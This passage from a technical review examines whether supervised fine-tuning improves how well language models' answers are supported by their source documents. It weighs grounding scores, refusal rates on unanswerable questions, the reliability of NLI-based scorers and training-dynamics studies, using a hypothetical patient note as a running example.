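| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.108 → 0.822 | 0.864 → 0.814 | 0.851 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.074 → 0.857 | 0.897 → 0.849 | 0.705 → 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.079 → 0.792 | 0.739 → 0.762 | 0.624 → 0.796 |

The gains with the 40-word prompt are large, but that prompt contains no instruction to cite sources, so an untuned model could give a fully supported answer and still score 0 for leaving out citations. With this prompt, the untuned models cited a document for only 4 to 14 percent of the claims that the documents supported.

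These figures can be used to estimate what share of their claims had support. A claim has to be both supported and cited to count, so the grounding score can't exceed the share of claims with support multiplied by the share with a citation. If the model with the highest grounding score (0.108) also had the highest citation rate (0.139), then at least 78 percent of its claims had support. The same calculation with the lowest figures gives 86 percent. These estimates are rough because the two measures average over claims slightly differently, but they suggest that most of the jump came from learning to cite.

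The 195-word prompt is a fairer test because it asks for citations and shows how to write them. With that prompt, grounding rose clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, hardly changed in Mistral-7B and fell by about 0.05 in the other two models.

This comparison may slightly understate SFT's benefit, because the judges' instructions are lenient and may hide differences that a strict entailment test would find. For example, if Mr Hall's note were the document, the judges might pass the claim that his ECG showed "atrial fibrillation with a rapid heart rate" because the note supports the claim's main point. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the untuned models, which tried to answer many questions that the documents couldn't answer, and those attempts affect their averages. Mishra and colleagues therefore calculated the range in which each model's score on the answerable questions alone must lie. With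 the two longer prompts, the range after SFT was entirely above the range before it in two of eight comparisons and overlapped it in the other six.

SFT also did not reliably help the models reach the right answer. On 487 questions with a single correct conclusion, the share of correct answers rose in seven of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, about as many as chance would produce. With the 40-word prompt, the share fell in three of the four models. Before training, 70 to 77 percent of answers to that prompt were correct, which is further evidence that the untuned models used the documents reasonably well.

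### Learning when not to answer

The clearest improvement was in refusals. The benchmark has 128 questions that the documents don't answer, so any substantive answer to them is unsupported. With the two longer prompts, which both give the exact wording of a refusal, the untuned models refused between 2 and 63 percent of these questions, and the fine-tuned models refused at least 94 percent.

The fine-tuned models refused more selectively, not simply more often. With the longest prompt, untuned Qwen2.5-7B refused 63 percent of the unanswerable questions but also 30 percent of the answerable ones that came with web documents. After SFT, it refused 96 percent of the unanswerable questions and 3 percent of those answerable ones.

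A fine-tuned model could have learned to recognise questions from the Trust-Align collection instead of judging the evidence. All 128 unanswerable questions came from this existing collection, which also supplied refusal examples for training, and their documents keep its format for web addresses. This shortcut is unlikely to fully explain the refusals, because when the fine-tuned models wrongly refused other questions, the panel had marked an average of only 12 to 20 percent of the documents as supporting, compared with over 40 percent when the models answered.

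Mishra and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on nearly the same examples with the trace removed. This comparison avoids the problem with citations because both versions of each model learned the citation format. With the 40-word prompt, Llama's grounding score was 0.72 without the trace and 0.86 with it, and Qwen's was 0.68 without it and 0.84 with it. Part of the gap comes from mistaken refusals, which score 0 and were more common without the trace. When these are excluded, the gap is about 0.10 for Llama and 0.12 for Qwen.

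So models seem to learn more from examples that show how to assess each document than from examples that show only the final answer, even though the loss is the same. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the versions with the assessments had 3 to 6 percent more source examples, as well as extra exercises in labelling documents. Their outputs were also about ten times as long, so they take more compute to run.

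### Reports on machine faults

In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, people checked the generated text for unsupported claims and did not penalise missing citations. The system diagnoses faults in bearings, which support rotating shafts. A neural network analyses the vibration signal and produces a short record containing the diagnosis, its confidence, a predicted vibration frequency and the frequency expected from physics. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then turns the record into a maintenance report.

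Chen and colleagues had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, write reports for 498 records. They told Claude which sections to write, to use the exact numbers from the record and not to include unsupported content. They kept 200 of the records for testing and used them to compare the fine-tuned Qwen model with the same model before SFT, prompted with either a minimal prompt, Claude's full instructions, or those instructions and one example report.

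| Setting | Reports with unsupported claims (%) | Reports with invented quantities (%) | Recommendations that match the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, minimal prompt | 18 | 10 | 26 |
| Untuned, full instructions | 12 | 6 | 54 |
| Untuned, full instructions and one example | 10 | 4 | 76 |
| After SFT, minimal prompt | 2 | 0 | 96 |

The raters didn't know which setting had produced each report, and a second rater checked the counts of both unsupported claims and invented quantities. The drop from 20 reports with unsupported claims to 4 is too large to attribute to chance.

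The reports from all four settings copied the numbers in the record correctly. The errors were additions, such as estimates of how much longer a bearing would last. In one case, the untuned model with full instructions wrote that the frequency was "consistent with resonance behavior", although the record contained no mention of resonance. The fine-tuned model's report on the same fault compared the predicted frequency with the expected one and described the vibration without guessing at its cause.

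This is the most direct evidence that SFT on supported examples can reduce unsupported statements. Even with detailed rules and an example, the untuned model made unsupported claims five times as often as the fine-tuned model. Its errors can't be blamed on not being told the format, which could explain the low grounding scores with the 40-word prompt.

However, the task is very narrow. All the records came from one dataset, with one type of bearing running at one speed and only three possible diagnoses. Each record has a handful of labelled fields, and the reports follow a fixed structure, so the model could do well by learning a template and filling in the values. To summarise Mr Hall's full medical record, the model would have to find the relevant facts in pages of free text and combine them, which this experiment doesn't test.

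The result may also depend on the size of the model. Claude wrote the training reports from the same full instructions that the 7-billion-weight Qwen model failed to follow reliably. Chen and colleagues don't report how often Claude's own reports contained unsupported claims. If the rate was close to 2 percent, SFT taught the small model to do what a stronger model could do from instructions alone. In that case, SFT is useful mainly where cost or privacy rules out the stronger model.

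## The case that the score exaggerates the gap

A sentence can get a low entailment score even when its source supports it. The NLI model may misread a clinical phrase, the evaluator may have chosen an unhelpful premise, or the scoring may require stricter inference than a doctor or lawyer would. Sceptics suspect that these problems explain much of what critics blame on SFT. They would attribute a score of 0.2 for a summary of Mr Hall's note as much to the scoring method as to the summary.

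### Low scores without fine-tuning

Models without task-specific fine-tuning can also score very low. Williams gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the records of 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. Each model summarised every trial three times, once each for healthcare providers, patients and the organisations that pay for treatment. Williams instructed them to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data. An NLI model scored each sentence of the 1,800 summaries, with the trial record as the premise. Mean entailment, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini.

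If a hospital fine-tunes its own model on such summaries and the model scores 0.20, that score alone doesn't show that SFT failed, because general models score about the same. The hospital also needs to know what its model scored before training, on the same records and with the same prompt and scorer. SFT helped if the earlier score was 0.15 and did harm if it was 0.45. Bao and colleagues had no such baseline.

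Williams's set-up probably lowered the scores. The page for his NLI model, *nli-deberta-v3-small*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the general corpora SNLI and MultiNLI as training data. A whole trial record is much longer than the premises in those corpora, and Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini had already found that long premises can lower scores. *TLDR at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) found a related problem with clinical trial reports. An NLI model's F1, averaged over the labels, rose by 0.184 when short summaries replaced premises that had been cut to fit the model.

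The instruction to acknowledge missing data may also have lowered the score. "The note does not give his blood pressure" is a correct and useful sentence about Mr Hall's note, but an NLI model could easily label it neutral because the note contains no statement that the reading is missing.

GPT-4o scored far better in a different set-up. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had GPT-4o explain computer-generated menstrual-health records to patients. They split each summary into single claims and checked them with a biomedical NLI model, using a short list of the record's fields as the premise. When GPT-4o was given a plain prompt, the NLI model labelled 74 percent of its claims as entailed. In Williams's study, GPT-4o's mean of 0.160 implies that at most 32 percent of its sentences could have scored above 0.5, since a larger share would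 have pushed the mean higher. Describing a short record is easier than summarising a trial, but the difference is large enough that readers should be wary of treating either figure as a property of GPT-4o.

Ayadi and colleagues also varied the premise while keeping the text fixed. In one condition, the models received plain-language definitions of medical terms along with the record. The definitions supported a sentence explaining that heart rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats, but the record alone didn't. Adding the definitions to the premise clearly lowered the measured rate of unsupported claims for all three models.

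Human writing can score low too. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) reports scores for human-written summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments and science fiction stories. With short retrieved passages as premises, SummaC-ZeroShot gave the legal summaries 0.38 and the fiction summaries 0.13. Nobody had checked how well the sources supported these summaries, and journalists' summaries often contain unsupported material, so the low scores may partly reflect unsupported content. But changing only the length of the premise also made a large difference. AlignScore, a scorer trained on entailment and related tasks, gave the same legal summaries 0.36 when each passage was a single sentence, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on either side, and 0.64 with two.

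### Unsupported claims and the neutral label

To check whether his scores track human judgement, Williams had one annotator rate 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The rank correlation between mean entailment and the combined rating was 0.304 (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.53). Summaries with higher mean entailment tended to get better ratings, but the tendency was weak, and its strength is very uncertain with so small a sample.

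The annotator's ratings don't show that the summaries were better than their scores suggest. The average rating for unsupported claims was 1.55, the worst of the six, so at least 45 percent of the summaries must have received the lowest mark. The annotator's ratings and the NLI model's scores both indicated poor support in general, but they didn't match on which summaries were better supported. The correlation between mean entailment and the rating for unsupported claims was −0.058, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.22.

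Williams explains this by saying that a plausible addition, such as a drug mechanism the record doesn't mention, can get a high entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But such an addition is neutral, like Mr Hall's high blood pressure. Hugging Face's *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference*, which describes a larger version of the same model, lists neutral among the model's outputs, and a high neutral probability means a low entailment probability.

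The NLI model may have mistakenly given some unsupported sentences high scores, but these can't have been common in the summaries by GPT-4o and Claude, where at most a third of all sentences scored above 0.5. A more likely explanation is that supported sentences also scored low. If the NLI model gives 0.1 both to an invented mechanism and to a correct paraphrase of the results, the average is a poor measure of how many invented claims a summary contains. The ratings may also have varied too little to correlate with anything, since so many were at the bottom of the scale. One could test these explanations by having a person mark sentences as supported or unsupported, then comparing the neutral probabilities of the two groups.

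The contradiction scores are even harder to interpret. Williams reports that they correlated positively with the rating for selective reporting, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.66, and concludes that they are sensitive to one-sided summaries. However, a high rating on his scale means balanced reporting. Unless he reversed the scale for this calculation, summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to be more balanced. Honest statements about missing data could produce that pattern if the NLI model classified them as contradictions.

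### Agreement with doctors

Doctors' judgements of individual statements provide a better test than one person's ratings of whole summaries. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, built a system that answers biomedical questions and cites research papers for each statement. To choose an automatic judge for the citations, they compared several models' verdicts with those of medical doctors on two questions:

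- Do the cited papers together fully support the statement?
- Does each individual paper support at least part of it?

The table shows agreement as kappa, where 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Full support | Support from each paper |
|---|---|---|
| SciFive-MedNLI (medical NLI) | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| JSL-MedPhi2-2.7B (medical) | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| UltraMedical (medical language model) | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
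| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Doctors with each other | 0.83 | 0.66 |

SciFive-MedNLI and JSL-MedPhi2-2.7B agreed with the doctors only slightly more often than chance would predict. UltraMedical did clearly better on full support, but not on individual papers. Two small general language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had the highest agreement on both questions, ahead of GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the general models had seen more medical literature in training, but they cannot check this. They also note that judging support takes medical knowledge as well as reasoning. For example, a paper cited for the claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19 may report only that many such patients had raised troponin, and a judge has to know that raised troponin indicates cardiac injury.

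The medical NLI models may also have been at a disadvantage because the judges could answer that a paper partly supports a statement. MedNLI has no such label, so a model trained on it has to assign these cases one of the other three labels.

Low agreement makes medical NLI models' scores an unreliable measure of support. But kappa doesn't show whether the models were too strict or too lenient, so these figures don't establish that the scores exaggerate the gap.

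Language models used as judges sometimes rely on what they know instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles and on versions altered to make a fact false. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2 percent of cases when the article was unaltered and the supported summary was true, and in 3.1 percent when the article was altered and the unsupported summary was true. The rate is low, but this is the error to worry about when a model's answers are correct but its sources don't support them.

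Carefully designed automatic measures can agree better with human judgments. In *MAPLE* (2026), which evaluates medical summaries that cite particular phrases as evidence, people answered the same yes-or-no questions as the automatic judges on 160 outputs. Every automatic measure correlated strongly with the matching human measure. The reported p-values imply correlations above about 0.6, twice what Williams found. All 160 outputs came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the result doesn't show that the measures work equally well for models with different writing styles.

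### Inferences that lawyers accept

Under the strictest standard of entailment, even a perfect NLI model would reject some statements that an expert would accept. ContractNLI is a dataset of statements about real non-disclosure agreements, labelled by whether the contract entails them. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of it using formal logic. Under their rule, a contract entails a statement only if the contract can't be true while the statement is false.

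They moved 71 examples from entailment to neutral and only 14 the other way. Their table implies that 210 examples had originally counted as entailed, so about a third lost that label. (The table covers 500 examples, although the text gives the number relabelled as 400, so the share is approximate.)

One of the 71 shows how a reasonable inference can fail. The contract says the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement says the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. These differ, although most readers would take them to mean the same thing. Suppose the agreement's stated purpose is evaluating a joint venture, and the owner later sends the recipient a customer list to get a shipping quote. The contract clause allows the recipient to use the list for the quote, but the statement forbids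 it.

The missing step is easy to see in terms of sets. Let $U$ be the purposes for which the recipient may use the information, $D$ the purposes for which the owner disclosed it, and $S$ the purposes stated in the agreement. The clause says that $U \subseteq D$, meaning that every permitted use is among the purposes of disclosure. The statement says that $U \subseteq S$. That follows only with the extra assumption

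$$D \subseteq S$$

which says that the owner discloses information only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer would usually take this for granted, and would usually be right. In the shipping example it is false.

If a model fine-tuned on contract summaries wrote this statement, a strict score would count it as unsupported. But it would probably pass the test of Rashkin and colleagues, which is whether an ordinary reader would affirm the statement according to the passage. Whether the strict score exaggerates the problem depends on the summary's use. The extra assumption does little harm to a business owner who wants the gist of an agreement, but it could decide a dispute over the customer list.

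Some of the new labels seem too strict even for formal purposes. Another contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", which surely includes speech. Yet the statement that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information is labelled neutral in the relabelled dataset. The two annotators agreed on 81 percent of labels, with a kappa of 0.63, and disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, so even people trained in formal reasoning find this boundary hard to draw.

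General language models applied a looser standard of entailment than the new labels. When given the annotation guidelines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled neutral examples as entailed in 20 percent of the dataset. It made the opposite mistake in only 2.5 percent. The other four models also erred more often toward entailment. Replacing an NLI model with a language model can therefore raise a support score partly because the standard is looser.

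However, the relabelling is evidence about standards of inference, not direct evidence about existing scores. NLI models learn from the judgements of crowdworkers and clinicians, who also fill in unstated assumptions, so the models may not apply the strict standard.

### People as the standard

All these comparisons treat human judgement as correct, but people also make mistakes. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether annotators who call a whole summary faithful have found every sentence supported. If Mr Hall's summary had two supported sentences and the false one about warfarin, it would be unfaithful under the strict rule, but an annotator might accept it because most of it is right.

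Zhang, Feng and Zhou used four existing datasets in which people had given each summary a single label. Five language models judged whether each sentence was supported. For each summary, the researchers computed the minimum of these verdicts, which is 0 if any sentence fails, and the mean, which gives partial credit. If people followed the strict rule and the models judged accurately, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

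On two datasets, the labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on one of these datasets was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two datasets, the mean correlated better for three of the five models, and the differences were mostly small.

One wrong verdict from a model can change the minimum from 1 to 0 but changes the mean much less, so model errors alone could produce this result. To rule that out, the researchers labelled 492 sentences themselves. They calculated the error rate above which the test would be invalid, and all five models stayed below it. They then reviewed summaries that people had called faithful but that contained at least one sentence all five models had rejected. Of the 78 sentences they checked, 61 were unsupported, and the share ranged from 50 to 89 percent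 across the datasets.

The annotators may have applied the strict rule but overlooked some errors, rather than averaging. They would then also accept a summary with one bad sentence more often than a summary with three. In both cases the labels are too lenient, and a scorer that correctly rejects a summary for one false sentence loses points when the annotators accepted it. Weak agreement with labels for whole summaries is therefore poor evidence that a scorer is too harsh.

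This leniency can't easily explain Williams's result, because mean entailment is an average and should agree better with an annotator who averages. The leniency also affects the *MedCite* comparison less, because those doctors judged one statement at a time. People are a more dependable standard when they check each statement against the source, although even then the doctors didn't always agree (their kappa for individual papers was 0.66).

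### Comparing two models with the same scorer

Defenders of the scores have a simple reply to much of this. A scorer that is too harsh is harsh to everyone, so its harshness can't explain why one model scores lower than another. Suppose that a source supports a share $s$ of a model's statements. The scorer accepts a share $h$ of the supported statements and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the unsupported ones. The share it accepts overall is

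$$hs + f(1-s) = f + (h-f)s$$

If two models have true shares $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $h$ and $f$ are the same for both, their scores differ by

$$(h-f)(s_2-s_1)$$

Suppose the scorer accepts only half of the supported statements and a tenth of the unsupported ones. A model with 80 percent of its statements supported scores 0.42, and a model with 60 percent scores 0.34. Both scores are much too low, but the better model still scores higher. In this case the scorer understates the gap between the models, giving 0.08 instead of 0.20.

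This reply is a reason not to dismiss every finding about SFT because of Williams's low scores. In the cardiac cases, Gemma-3-27B's average grounding score fell from 37 to 1 on a scale from −100 to 100, with the same NLI model and patients before and after fine-tuning. If the NLI model were constantly harsh, it would have lowered both scores, so harshness wouldn't by itself explain the drop. The same reasoning applies to improvements, such as Legal-LED's higher SummaC score after training on Indian judgments.

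The reply holds only if $h$ is clearly larger than $f$ and both stay the same when a model's writing changes. If a medical NLI model accepts supported and unsupported statements at nearly the same rate, $h-f$ is close to 0, and even a large real difference between two models will barely change the score. The second condition is also doubtful, because SFT is most effective at changing how a model writes.

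### When training changes the style

SFT makes a model's output resemble the example answers in length, vocabulary and format as well as content. If a hospital's letters use clinical shorthand, the fine-tuned model may write "71M, palps, AF on ECG" where it used to write full sentences. Mr Hall's note supports both versions equally, but an NLI model trained on photo captions and ordinary prose may accept the full sentences more readily. Suppose 80 percent of the statements are supported both before and after SFT, but the new style lowers $h$ from 0.5 to 0.3. With $f$ still at 0.1, the score falls from 0.42 to 0.26.

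Mujahid and colleagues measured how much style affects scorers' results. They had GPT-4o rewrite the human-written summaries in several ways meant to preserve their meaning, then scored the rewrites. The table shows the average scores for the legal summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Original | Simplified | Condensed | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZeroShot | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
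| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion weights) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

SummaC-ZeroShot scored the simplified summaries 0.15 higher than the condensed ones, a larger difference than most of those between legal models in the earlier studies. MiniCheck's score barely changed with these rewrites, but it fell to 0.40 when GPT-4o rephrased the summaries with negations meant to preserve the meaning. Nobody checked the rewrites by hand, so some of the score differences may reflect real errors, especially with the negations. For the three styles in the table, though, an automatic check found that less than 1 percent of rewritten sentences contradicted the original.

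Phrases with no content can also raise the score. Ramprasad and Wallace added stock phrases such as "the document discusses" to the ends of summaries. Scores from NLI-based and specialised scorers typically rose by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected real errors. The increases were often larger than the score differences between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. Scores from the trained version of SummaC didn't rise at all when people corrected the errors. A model that learned from its training examples to write "the record shows that" could therefore score higher without being more faithful to the record.

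Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one unsupported sentence. If each sentence independently has a 95 percent chance of being supported, a three-sentence summary has an 86 percent chance of being fully supported, and a ten-sentence summary has a 60 percent chance. If SFT makes answers longer, a score based on the worst sentence will tend to fall, but an average over sentences won't fall for this reason.

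Differences between untuned models show the same problem. In Williams's study, Gemini's mean entailment was 0.09 higher than GPT-4o's, although the annotator gave the models broadly similar ratings. In the same study, giving the models related research abstracts raised mean entailment by 0.0125. This increase was highly statistically significant with 1,800 pairs of summaries, but the test doesn't show whether the summaries became better supported or only easier for the NLI model to match to the record.

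In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), a system that reported 46 percent of patients' abnormal readings and all the long-lasting ones got a SummaC score of 0.38. A simpler system that reported 19 percent of abnormal readings and none of the long-lasting ones scored 0.44. Leaving out an abnormal reading doesn't make the rest of a summary unsupported, so the scores may be accurate measures of support. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a higher entailment score as a sign of a better clinical summary.

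Style could explain some of the fall in grounding after SFT on the cardiac cases, because the models were trained on answers written by other models. It is a less plausible explanation for the rise in contradicted diagnoses in Gemma-3-27B, since an unfamiliar style should more often lead an NLI model to label an answer neutral than contradictory. Scoring the outputs with a second NLI model would help separate style from grounding only if the two models respond differently to style, and they may not, because many NLI models share training data.

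A more direct check is to have people label a sample of statements from the model before SFT and another sample from after it, without knowing which is which. The evaluator can then estimate $h$ and $f$ separately for each version and correct the score:

$$s = \frac{\text{score} - f}{h - f}$$

In the shorthand example, the score after SFT is 0.26, with $h = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$. The corrected share is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80 percent, the same as before training. When $h$ and $f$ are close, a small error in either estimate changes the corrected share a lot.

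## What the training examples teach about using a source

If imitation teaches only form, as critics of SFT argue, a model should use its sources about equally well whatever the training examples contain. If SFT's defenders are right, examples built on sources should make the model's output better supported by its sources, and examples without sources should have no effect on support or reduce it. Several experiments can test these predictions because they change the examples but keep the ordinary SFT loss.

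### Training with sources, then without them

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in two stages. The first stage used examples with sources, either questions with retrieved passages or news articles with summaries. The second used about 257,000 general instructions and responses, from which they had removed any that came with a source. After each stage, they asked the model to summarize supplied text or use it to answer questions in full sentences, told it not to add new information, and scored the output with SummaC-ZeroShot.

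The second stage cut the average SummaC score from 0.82 to 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1, while GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Word overlap with the reference answers hardly changed (0.34 before, 0.32 after), so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed the loss of support.

The responses in the second stage were also much longer, averaging 305 tokens compared with 76 for the news summaries, and a model that learns to write more has more room to add things. To check whether length explained the drop in score, Wu and colleagues looked separately at answers no longer than the reference and at answers more than 100 tokens longer. The score fell substantially in both groups, though more for the longer answers.

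They also ran the experiment in the other direction, starting with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that its developers had already fine-tuned on conversations. The table shows its scores before further SFT, after SFT on the examples with sources, and after SFT on a mixture of those examples and general instructions.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | After SFT with sources | After SFT on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
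| News summaries (SummaC) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Full-sentence answers (SummaC) | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| WikiSum summaries (SummaC) | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Following open-ended instructions | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The WikiSum result is the most informative, because the training data contained no WikiSum examples. The model must have learned something about using sources that carries over to a new kind of text. It may have learned mainly to copy, since the news summaries it trained on take much of their wording from the article. Copying also tends to raise SummaC scores, and nobody rated the answers by hand.

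Training on the mixture kept nearly all of the gain in support and lost only 0.04 on following instructions, so most of the trade-off that Wu and colleagues describe between the two comes from leaving out one kind of example.

A method called RESET improved on the mixture. The model trained on the mixture writes several answers to each prompt, automatic judges score them, and the model then trains further on the best one. For prompts with a source, the score counts support from the source twice as much as task performance. Training on 8,000 such answers raised average SummaC from 0.80 to 0.85, and training on 2,000 answers chosen from more candidates raised it to 0.92. Because SummaC was used both to select the answers and to measure the result, some of the gain may be specific to SummaC.

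The fall from 0.82 to 0.55 may simply be forgetting, as a model can lose a skill its training no longer includes. It doesn't show that SFT on examples that include sources teaches a model to ignore them.

### Copying first, additions later

What a model learns early and late in training can suggest what the examples teach. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, at ten points during fine-tuning. At each point, the models summarised 800 articles from each of three collections.

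At first the summaries copied heavily from the articles. On XSum, the BBC collection in which Maynez and colleagues had found so much unsupported material, BART was copying as little as the journalists did after only a tenth of the training. Its copying then levelled off, but an automatic checker found factual errors in a gradually growing share of its sentences. Meanwhile its score on ROUGE, the usual measure of quality, rose from 41.9 to 44.7 out of 100.

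Individual words showed the same order. One article described a suspect package at a politician's office, and the journalist's summary included the word "Party", which the article didn't support. BART learned to predict "package" early and "Party" only later, with less confidence. This happens because a model can quickly reduce its loss on words that it can find in the article. The remaining loss comes largely from the journalist's additions, and the model can reduce its loss on those additions only by learning to guess them.

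Goyal and colleagues therefore changed the loss partway through training to ignore the tokens that were still hardest to predict. This made XSum summaries more factual without increasing how much they copied from the source. The method could backfire on medical records, though, because an unusual dose in a discharge letter is also hard to predict until the model learns to read it from the record. Ignoring the dose would remove one of the most useful examples of how to use the source.

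### Reliance on the source rises, then falls

Unsupported examples can't explain every decline. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's use of its source can peak early in fine-tuning even when every training answer appears in its source. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general instruction datasets, and tested them every 50 steps on sources that contradict well-known facts. In one source, an earthquake destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. A model that names Herat as the capital has followed the source, while one that names Kabul has used parametric knowledge.

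As Llama 2 trained on the TULU dataset, the share of answers that followed the source rose from about 30 to 60 percent, then fell to around 35. On passages about fictional world events, the share rose from 40 to almost 90 percent before falling. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training examples once. Scores on standard tests, including one of reading comprehension, kept improving long after the peak. Telling the model to answer only from the source did not prevent the decline.

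Llama 2 still finished slightly above its starting point on TULU, but a version in between was much better. Comparing only the first and last versions would show just the small improvement.

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall in reliance on the source, mostly with Llama 2 and a dataset called Alpaca. To check whether the model had memorised facts that contradict the test sources, they removed every example that mentioned a country or capital, but reliance still fell. To check whether Alpaca contained too few sources, they trained on only the examples that have one, about 30 percent of the dataset, and found the same fall. Training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word, also produced the same fall.

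The remaining explanation is that many training examples come with a source the model doesn't need. A model can say which country Lionel Messi plays for without reading the supplied account of his career if it already knows the answer. In other examples, the model needs the source only for the start of the answer. Suppose the source names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers. During SFT, the model sees the earlier tokens of the example answer, so after the first player's name it can complete the list from memory.

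To test this, they measured how well the model could predict each example's answer without the source, and removed the quarter of examples it predicted best. When they trained on the rest, the model's reliance on the source barely fell with Alpaca and didn't fall at all with SQuAD.

This supports the defenders' belief that the examples matter, but it also shows that their usual condition, that the source supports each answer, is too weak. SQuAD meets that condition, yet training on the full dataset still made the model rely on sources less after the early peak. The examples also have to be ones the model can't answer without the source.

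### Why training changes direction

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a one-layer language model. The version below is simplified and uses invented numbers. Let $a$ be the share of its attention that the model gives to the source. The rest goes to the subject of the question, which brings up memorized facts. Let $u$ and $m$ be the strengths of the source and of memory, with $m$ larger than $u$. If the model hasn't memorized the answer, the correct answer's raw score comes only from the source and is $ua$. If it has, memory also contributes, and the raw score is $ua + m(1-a)$.

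Since training raises a correct answer's raw score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, the overall push on $a$ with equal numbers of the two kinds of example is

$$u(1-p_1) - (m-u)(1-p_2)$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the correct answer when the model needs the source, and $p_2$ the probability when it already knows the answer. Let $u$ be 5 and $m$ be 15, and suppose there are 20 wrong answers, each with a raw score of 0.

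| Attention on the source | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Push towards the source | Push towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | over 0.99 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Early in training, the model does badly on the examples that need the source, so they have the most influence on training and the model's attention shifts to the source. Once the model does well on them, the other examples have more influence. On those, the model would give the target text a higher probability by relying on memory, so its attention shifts away from the source again.

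In this simplified version, the two pushes balance when about 95 percent of attention is on the source. With very small training steps, attention would settle there and never fall. The proof by Goyal and colleagues likewise covers only two steps at a suitable learning rate, where the first moves attention towards the source and the second moves it back. A long decline therefore needs another cause. They propose that training also stores answers in the weights, so an example that needed its source at first may not need it later. Questions with no source add a further push towards memory.

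During Llama 2's training on Alpaca, its attention rose and fell as the theory predicts. The paper doesn't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

### Limited remedies

Removing the examples that don't need their source is possible only if the dataset stores sources separately from instructions, and many datasets don't. Removing them also lowered scores on standard tests. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried adding examples whose sources contradict known facts. When they added such examples to Alpaca, in a number equal to 10 percent of the data, the model followed false biographies more often. It was no better at tasks such as ending a famous quotation with a different word, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 percent. Training only the weights that direct attention helped on the fictional world events but not on biographies or quotations.

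The two groups' filters may work better together. Goyal, Xu and colleagues ignore words that remain hard to predict when the model has the source. Goyal, Baek and colleagues remove examples that are easy to predict without it. The most useful words for teaching a model to read its source should be hard to predict without the source and easy with it. One could measure this for each token $w$ as

$$\log p(w \mid \text{instruction and source}) - \log p(w \mid \text{instruction only})$$

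Suppose that in a letter about Mr Hall, "fibrillation" has a probability of 0.05 without his note and 0.90 with it. The difference in natural log probability is 2.9. If the letter also says that he is retired, which the note doesn't mention, "retired" might have a probability of 0.02 either way, a difference of 0. A stock phrase such as "presented with" would also get about 0, because the model predicts it well with or without the note. Neither group tested such a measure.

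The results on false sources are only indirect evidence about entailment. Goyal, Baek and colleagues call their accuracy check entailment, but it tests only whether the right answer appears in the output, as do most of the scores that Lee and colleagues report. Mr Hall's note is unlikely to contradict anything the model knows, so a summary of it is more likely to fail by adding something plausible that the note doesn't say. These tests don't detect such additions.

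### Newer models

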